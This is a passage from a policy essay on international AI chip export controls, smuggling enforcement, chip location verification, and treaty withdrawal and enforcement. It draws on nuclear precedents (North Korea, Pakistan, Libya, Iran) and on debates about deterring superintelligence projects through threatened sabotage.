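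The largest case concerns the server maker Supermicro. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including one of its co-founders, with diverting servers through a company in Southeast Asia. None of the three has been convicted. The shipments that prosecutors specifically trace to China were worth at least $510 million, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* (2026). The $2.5 billion often reported as the value of the smuggled goods is what the intermediary bought in two years. The indictment also describes dummy servers and swapped labels meant to fool auditors. An inspector who only counts boxes could miss this, so auditors need to switch on some machines and read the identity of the chips inside.

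At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he placed the problem far down the supply chain, with "our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export law. He said the company had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, and that its general counsel had stopped sales after Megaspeed blocked some inspections.

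That account is plausible for many small resales but less so for a customer as large as Megaspeed. According to reports cited by Epoch, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only 86,000 at its sites. The gap of more than a third does not prove smuggling, but a bank that could not account for that share of a customer's money would have to report it. The general counsel testified in private to two House committees the day before the Senate hearing. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that lawmakers afterward said the counsel had contradicted Huang, and that they doubted Nvidia's controls were strict enough.

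The government has also spent little on enforcement. CNAS calculated that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double the Commerce Department's annual budget for enforcing export controls. It recommended paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does. This could work well for AI chips, because a large diversion needs drivers, technicians and accountants, and any of them could report it long before anything odd appeared in a trade database.

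### Checking where a chip is

A chip that could prove its location would shorten the search considerably. In the simplest design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number and the chip signs it with a secret key. The server measures how long the answer takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × response time ÷ 2

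CNAS proposed making importers show periodically that their chips are not in China, since the time a chip takes to answer a server limits how far away it can be. A chip in southern Malaysia could answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, while a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A slow network can make a chip look further away than it is, but not closer.

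The method fails if someone extracts the key and puts it in another device near the server. It also cannot force a smuggled chip to respond, but officials would still know within days that 5,000 chips had stopped responding and who had bought them. The check does not identify who is using the chip, so it would not expose a Chinese customer renting computing power in Malaysia.

Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install software that can report where their chips are. This is a sensible start, but a company that intends to smuggle chips might never switch them on in its own data centre.

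The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, by Eastland, reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill. The one committee chairman who had not yet approved did so on 3 December. Neither chamber had voted on the final package by then, but the three measures will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

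- The **Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
- The **AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions against remote access, which could settle some of the doubts about November's rule. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, describes an earlier House version that gave Congress 30 days to stop certain licences.
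- The **MATCH Act** covers chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose the controls on their companies if talks failed. The version of April 2026 gave allies 150 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). Negotiators have since softened a ban on servicing machines already in China into a licence requirement.

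Allied governments could fairly object to the MATCH Act. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of a policy that Congress had chosen. An agreement that covered some of that cost would be more likely to last.

### Whether the controls have worked

Supporters of the controls can point to a large gap between American and Chinese hardware. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. It also says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. Companies also pay smugglers' prices for Nvidia hardware, which they would be unlikely to do if domestic chips worked as well for them.

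Huang has argued the opposite for years. He told reporters in December 2025 that the restrictions had not slowed China's progress in AI (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). He has also warned that they encourage Chinese companies to build their own competitive chips. Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake, but some of the evidence supports him. Huawei says its next AI chip will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, and Beijing has reportedly been reluctant to let Chinese companies buy the H200 even though Washington now permits some sales.

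Chinese models complicate both arguments. The best of them trail the American leaders by only some months, so a large shortage of chips has not produced an equally large gap in capability. That could mean the controls matter less than their supporters think, or that Chinese developers have got around them. Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of Chinese models and found patterns suggesting that Moonshot AI and DeepSeek had trained their recent models on Blackwell chips. The developers could have rented those chips lawfully abroad, but either way the models are poor evidence of what China could do without American hardware.

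The controls have probably both slowed Chinese AI and sped up Chinese chipmaking. The second effect is easy to exaggerate, because China would have wanted its own chip industry anyway. It set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the main controls. The same controls should work for much longer against a holdout with no chip industry than against China, as long as China does not become the holdout's supplier.

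### A second set of controls

China has begun to build its own export controls. In October 2025, ten days after the United States published its ownership rule, China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to sell certain goods containing as little as 0.1% Chinese rare earths by value. The rules also covered companies owned 50% or more by listed parties. They closely resembled the American controls on chips, but applied to minerals.

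On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to serve foreign customers through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would stay exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler procedure. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies before exporting them.

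If the draft becomes law, a cloud company in Malaysia that wanted to run a restricted Chinese model on Nvidia chips might need permission from both Washington and Beijing. It would have to tell Washington who its customers were and satisfy Beijing about the model, and either government could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. Smaller countries would then face two supplier systems with no common rules.

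The United States and China could still cooperate on a narrow point by telling each other when they refuse an AI sale. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members tell one another about refusals so that a buyer cannot simply go to the next supplier, but they have no such arrangement for AI. If Washington refuses a company on suspicion of a biological weapons project, the company can apply to a Chinese supplier, which may know nothing about the refusal.

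## Withdrawal, sabotage and force

Export controls can slow a state that rejects an AI regime, but they cannot make it join. A member that already has its chips can leave. The remaining members then have to decide how easily to let it go, and whether they would sabotage or attack a project they considered dangerous. Governments have made both decisions about nuclear weapons, with mixed results.

### North Korea's exit from the NPT

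Under Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a member may leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. The member judges its own reasons, so nobody can veto its departure.

North Korea first gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection. It suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before its withdrawal would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it ended the suspension and declared that it would leave the treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice. Critics argue that Article X has no provision for pausing a notice, so North Korea had to start again and could not have left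 before April.

The treaty's members have never settled the dispute over North Korea's withdrawal. Many of them do not recognise it, and the United States considers North Korea in breach of the treaty (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). At a 2003 meeting, the chairman avoided ruling on the matter by keeping North Korea's nameplate in his custody.

The legal argument had little effect on the weapons programme. North Korea had expelled the inspectors in December 2002, before it gave notice of withdrawal, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions until the first nuclear test in October 2006, 45 months after that notice. In 2009 the Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before leaving. It also encouraged nuclear exporters to reserve the right to take back what they had sold if the buyer withdrew. An AI regime could put the same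 condition in every contract for chips, but enforcing it would still require someone to recover them.

### How much notice an AI treaty should require

Finke examined eight agreements on arms and the environment and recommends four months' notice of withdrawal from a treaty that limits training compute. Members may fear being overtaken by a state outside the treaty. If such a state, previously far behind, gets enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data centre for them, Finke argues that members should be able to leave before the data centre is finished. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows 12 months, but one developer completed a frontier facility in about four, so Finke uses the shorter time. About 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had a longer notice period.

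Four months could still be too long. In 2024, xAI built its first Colossus data centre in Memphis in four months, partly because it moved into an empty factory. An outsider that rented a finished data centre would need no building time, and better algorithms keep reducing the size of the site it needs. Finke accepts that building times may shorten, and would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

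The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI addresses the danger that a departing state will race ahead in AI development. The state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its chipmaking equipment and every cluster larger than 16 H100s. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the members may still use force against it.

If a member with 50,000 H100s gave notice under Finke's terms, it could start a 10²⁶ FLOP run after four months and finish about two months later. Under MIRI's terms, it would have to give up its chips and would have nothing to train on. A state that was leaving because a rival had cheated would probably refuse to give up its chips while the rival kept its own, and a government that foresaw this might never join. Finke warns that members are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty.

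Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the NPT despite the consequences, and suggest technical ways to enforce an agreement against a country that leaves. The United States and China could install switches in each other's large clusters that let either country shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, new chips could stop working unless several countries regularly renewed their permission, or members could put their most important data centres in third countries. Any of these would work better than a promise, but a government would have to trust a rival with the power to turn off AI services that its hospitals and banks relied on, and hackers would have a strong incentive to find the switch.

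Under general treaty law, a state specially affected by another member's serious breach may suspend its own duties towards the offender without leaving the treaty. An AI treaty could build on this by letting members exceed a limit by as much as a confirmed violator has, but only until the violation ends. Fewer states would then need to leave. If a state still gave notice of withdrawal, the other members could stop delivering new chips to it that day and keep inspectors in place until the withdrawal took effect.

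### Pakistan and the Khan network

Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, decided in 1972 to build a bomb, after losing a war with India. In 1978, under American pressure, France stopped work on a plutonium extraction plant it had sold to Pakistan. By then Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch company involved in uranium enrichment, had brought centrifuge designs home, so Pakistan built its first bombs from uranium. It first started up a reactor to produce plutonium for weapons in 1998. The pressure on France probably delayed Pakistan's plutonium production without delaying its first bomb by much.

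The United States twice eased sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear program when it needed Pakistan's help. It cut off aid in 1979 but resumed it after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. It cut off most aid again in 1990, after those troops had left. By then Pakistan could probably build a nuclear weapon, and it tested several in May 1998, about two weeks after India's tests. The United States imposed new sanctions, then waived most of them after the attacks of September 2001. A state that refused to join an AI regime could escape sanctions in the same way if it had a military base or a mineral that the members needed.

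Khan also turned the programme's suppliers into a business that sold centrifuge technology to Iran from 1987, and later to North Korea and Libya. Western intelligence services had been watching him since the 1970s. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had twice asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan because the agency wanted to keep following his activities.

The seizure of parts bound for Libya in October 2003 helped force Pakistan to act. Khan confessed on television the following February, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Interdiction broke up Khan's network, but only 16 years after its first known sale. Nobody could be sure of recovering every copy of the designs, and an AI regime would have the same difficulty with model weights.

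### North Korea after 2002

A negotiated freeze delayed North Korea's nuclear program for longer than any known penalty did. In 1994 North Korea agreed to stop producing plutonium in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and it kept its plutonium plants shut for eight years. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment and the oil deliveries stopped.

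UN sanctions on North Korea began after its 2006 nuclear test and covered most of its exports by the end of 2017. North Korea still carried out five more tests and had about 50 warheads in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Sanctions must have made the nuclear programme slower and more expensive, but nobody knows by how much. UN investigators found that North Korea had paid for part of the programme by stealing cryptocurrency. In March 2024 Russia, which had voted for the sanctions, vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored them. The US government said Russia was by then buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine.

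### Libya

Libya joined the NPT in 1975 but secretly bought centrifuges and a bomb design from Khan's network. It approached Britain and the United States in March 2003 and announced in December that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Within weeks, American aircraft had flown out the most sensitive equipment. Researchers disagree about why Muammar Gaddafi's government gave up the programmes. It had endured years of sanctions, watched the United States prepare to invade Iraq, and had a shipment of centrifuge parts intercepted. But it had also sought better relations with Washington since the 1990s, so the threat of force may only have determined the timing.

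The United States lifted most of its sanctions on Libya in 2004. In 2011, NATO aircraft intervened in an uprising there under a UN mandate to protect civilians, and rebels killed Gaddafi that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already called Libya's disarmament a trick to make the country easier to invade. In 2018, North Korea threatened to cancel a summit with President Trump after his national security adviser, John Bolton, offered Libya as a model.

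Libya was years away from a bomb when Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and nobody had promised to protect him from a revolt. But a government that fears for its survival will remember that he disarmed and then fell with Western help in 2011. If members of an AI regime ask a state to close a frontier AI project, that state would want them to promise not to exploit its weakness afterwards. Such a promise is hard to believe, because the leaders who make it may not be in office eight years later.

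### Iran

Iran has faced more kinds of pressure than the other three countries, and is still a member of the NPT:

| Measure | Estimated delay | What Iran did next |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, 2009–2010 | A few months to two years | Replaced about 1,000 damaged centrifuges |
| Nuclear deal of 2015 | Over three years under strict limits | Exceeded the limits from 2019, a year after the United States left the deal |
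| Sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant, April 2021 | About nine months, on an early estimate | Began enriching uranium to 60% within a week |
| Israeli and American strikes, June 2025 | A few months to two years | Refused inspections at the bombed sites |
| American and Israeli strikes from February 2026 | No reliable public estimate | Closed the Strait of Hormuz; lawmakers proposed leaving the NPT |

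The 2015 deal also lengthened the time Iran would have needed to produce enough uranium for one bomb, from two or three months to about a year, and inspectors could check that Iran was keeping to the terms. The attacks did more visible damage but made Iran's remaining capability harder to measure.

In June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further, according to the Reuters story in Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026). Strikes that month destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the IAEA and Western governments believe most of the uranium survived. Iran had declared a fourth plant shortly before the war. As of February 2026, inspectors had not visited it and did not know exactly where it was.

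Iran let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged nuclear sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). But Iran told the U.N. nuclear agency that normal safeguards at the bombed sites were "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Inspectors are supposed to check highly enriched uranium every month, but the agency could no longer say how much Iran had or where it was. The United States and Israel attacked again the day after the agency circulated these findings.

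Nine months later, the uranium was still in dispute. The United States wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate it, while Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, refused to send it abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Araghchi also asked why Iran should sign an agreement that might last two months, and said fighting had resumed 15 days after a ceasefire in June.

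Iranian lawmakers have registered ten proposals to leave the NPT (UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*). In November the chairman of parliament's national security committee said parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leadership had decided to leave (Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*). The foreign ministry said no such decision had been made, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's Russian edition. Withdrawal would end Iran's treaty duty to admit inspectors after three months, though it would not prove that Iran was building a bomb.

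Each attack has set Iran's nuclear program back by at most a year or two, and the strikes have led to a regional war and the loss of most of what inspectors knew. Supporters of the strikes can fairly point out that Iran has no known nuclear weapon, and it might have built one by now without them.

Two earlier Israeli strikes had opposite results. In 1981 Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that the attack led Iraq to begin a secret weapons programme with far more staff and money. Inspectors discovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria, which never rebuilt it. Syria had depended on North Korean help for the reactor, whereas Iraq and Iran had many scientists of their own. Similarly, a strike would probably do more lasting harm to an AI programme that relied on imported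 chips than to one in a country that could make them.

### MIRI's ladder

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows members to use force against a project that aims at superintelligence, in a member state or elsewhere. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. In a talk on the plan, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also suggests stepping up inspections, as the 2015 nuclear deal did in Iran. If these measures fail, members may turn to cyber operations, the seizure of chips and finally military action against the hardware.

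The draft limits the use of force. The acting state needs credible evidence, and its response must be proportionate. It must announce what it is targeting and what would make it stop. It may not use the operation to take territory or change a government, which partly addresses the fear that Libya's fate created. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the coalition's council reviews the action.

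Any member may act on its own reading of the evidence, and the review comes too late to prevent a mistake. Evidence about hidden weapons can be badly wrong. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because they believed it had restarted its nuclear programme. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991. Evidence about AI could be even more ambiguous, since the same data centre might be used to train a prohibited model or to answer customers' questions.

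The council may also be a weak judge. It begins with only the United States and China and decides on inspections by consensus, so if it reviewed attacks the same way, either country could block a finding against itself. MIRI's earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, had a council of 15 states that decided most matters by majority vote. Such a council would be fairer to smaller countries, but the two great powers would be less likely to accept it.

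A non-member would have a stronger legal objection, because it never agreed to the regime's rules. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to a state's response to an armed attack. Some governments accept a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, but training a model is not obviously an attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor, and a treaty between other states could not have taken away Iraq's right to complain.

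Sanctions can also be too slow. Those on Iran took years to produce a deal, while a state with 50,000 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 14 hours. The draft lets members skip the early steps in "time-sensitive situations", but most cases involving AI could easily qualify. Bombing the data centre after training might achieve little, because the developer could already have copied the weights elsewhere. The members would do better to agree in advance which steps they could take within days, such as stopping deliveries, closing rented computing accounts and demanding an inspection.

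### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of coercion that requires no treaty. A state that built a superintelligence might be able to dominate all others, or could endanger everyone by losing control of it. Rivals would fear both outcomes, so they would threaten to sabotage the state's project before it succeeded. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It argues that governments should make the threat more stable by explaining what would provoke them and how they would escalate.

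MIRI's coalition would mostly threaten states with weaker AI industries than its own. This version applies above all to the United States and China. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends it against several critics.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it, so it has little reason to stop before an attack. If a project costs 10 and success would be worth 100, the state would still expect a return of 20 with an 80% chance that sabotage would stop the project, and would go ahead. To deter it, the chance would have to exceed 90%, or the rival would have to threaten a further penalty.

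Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to continue. That state would have to spend money on protecting its data centres instead of on research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also expect that few governments would persist if they foresaw increasingly severe responses. This is reasonable, but much of the deterrence then comes from the later responses, which are also the most likely to start a war.

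#### Seeing a project in time

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* objects that rivals cannot observe AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are computing. David Abecassis, one of Scher's co-authors, adds that once AI systems did all the research, they might reach superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months or years. They also argue that spying on most laboratories is easy, and that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground.

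Those points apply best to today's largest projects. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of six each year, a run that takes 50,000 H100s and about 70 megawatts today will need only about 1,400 chips and two megawatts in two years. A search could easily miss a site that small. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes from such trends that a deterrence regime would probably be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept this, since they want deterrence to hold for some years while states build a verification system.

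Deterrence also conflicts with the aim of protecting models from theft. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a laboratory's security would have to be good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but poor enough to let rival governments watch and sabotage its work. It is hard to see how a company could deliberately maintain that level of security. Inspections would be a better way to let rival governments monitor its work, because the company could keep its defences against everyone else.

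#### Where the red line is

Critics say that no clear act in AI development would justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose one, which is using a large number of AI systems to design the next generation without human help. They add that the line does not have to be exact. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

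The comparison only partly works. A power failure is unmistakable, whereas developers hand over their research to AI systems gradually and in private. A rival that waited for full automation might act too late, and one that acted earlier could find that its own companies had already gone just as far. A measurable line, such as an undeclared training run above an agreed size, would be easier to enforce but less closely related to the danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests another possible line, training a model that reaches a specified level of skill at cyberattacks, but a rival could check that only with access to the model.

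#### Attacking a nuclear-armed state

Israel bombed reactors or enrichment plants in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, when none of these countries had nuclear weapons. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's plutonium plant, but officials expected a war that would kill enormous numbers of people in South Korea, and they negotiated instead. Nobody has bombed a North Korean nuclear site since the country tested a weapon. The United States and China, the main targets of deterrence by sabotage, both have nuclear weapons.

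A nuclear arsenal does not deter every attack. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to destroy several nuclear-capable Russian bombers, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But the two countries were already at war. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes, past sabotage has mostly happened in wartime, and destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. Covert cyber operations are more plausible, since the Stuxnet cyberattack did not lead to a war, but they would be less reliable, because a developer could restore a damaged training run from saved files.

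Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is among those who doubt that AI sabotage could deter the way nuclear retaliation does, partly because the victim may not know who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fear of sabotage can discourage a project no matter who would carry out the sabotage. That is true before an attack, but afterwards the victim could retaliate against the wrong country.

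More broadly, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the dangers critics describe come from a race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal. *Against racing to AGI* partly agrees, finding that the risk of escalation rises both under deterrence and in an unrestrained race, but it still counts this risk as a substantial drawback of deterrence. A government that thinks a race is likely may reasonably prefer a stated threat to a surprise attack. It has less reason to make the threat if a verified agreement is achievable.

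#### Hiding and hurrying

A threat of sabotage can also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Iraq hid its programme after the strike on Osirak, and Iran enriched to a higher level after the 2021 sabotage. A state with a secret AI project could respond to the threat by spreading its chips over several sites or training its model sooner than planned. MIRI accepts that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it thinks it can finish before anyone stops it, and that other states with chips might then abandon the treaty and join the race. Scher sees a similar risk before a treaty takes effect, since governments that expected inspectors in a year could use the time to set aside chips for a secret site.

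Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid heavily protecting their data centres and to open them to some inspection, so that rivals feel less need to strike early. They argue that governments will accept serious verification only if forced to, and that the threat of sabotage could force them. Iran's history partly supports this argument, because the 2015 deal followed years of sanctions and sabotage. But the deal also gave Iran relief from sanctions and let it keep a limited enrichment programme. In 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared their proposal to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. That campaign has since left inspectors unable to find the uranium. A state is more likely to open its data centres under threat if it also knows what it may keep and trusts that the threats will stop.
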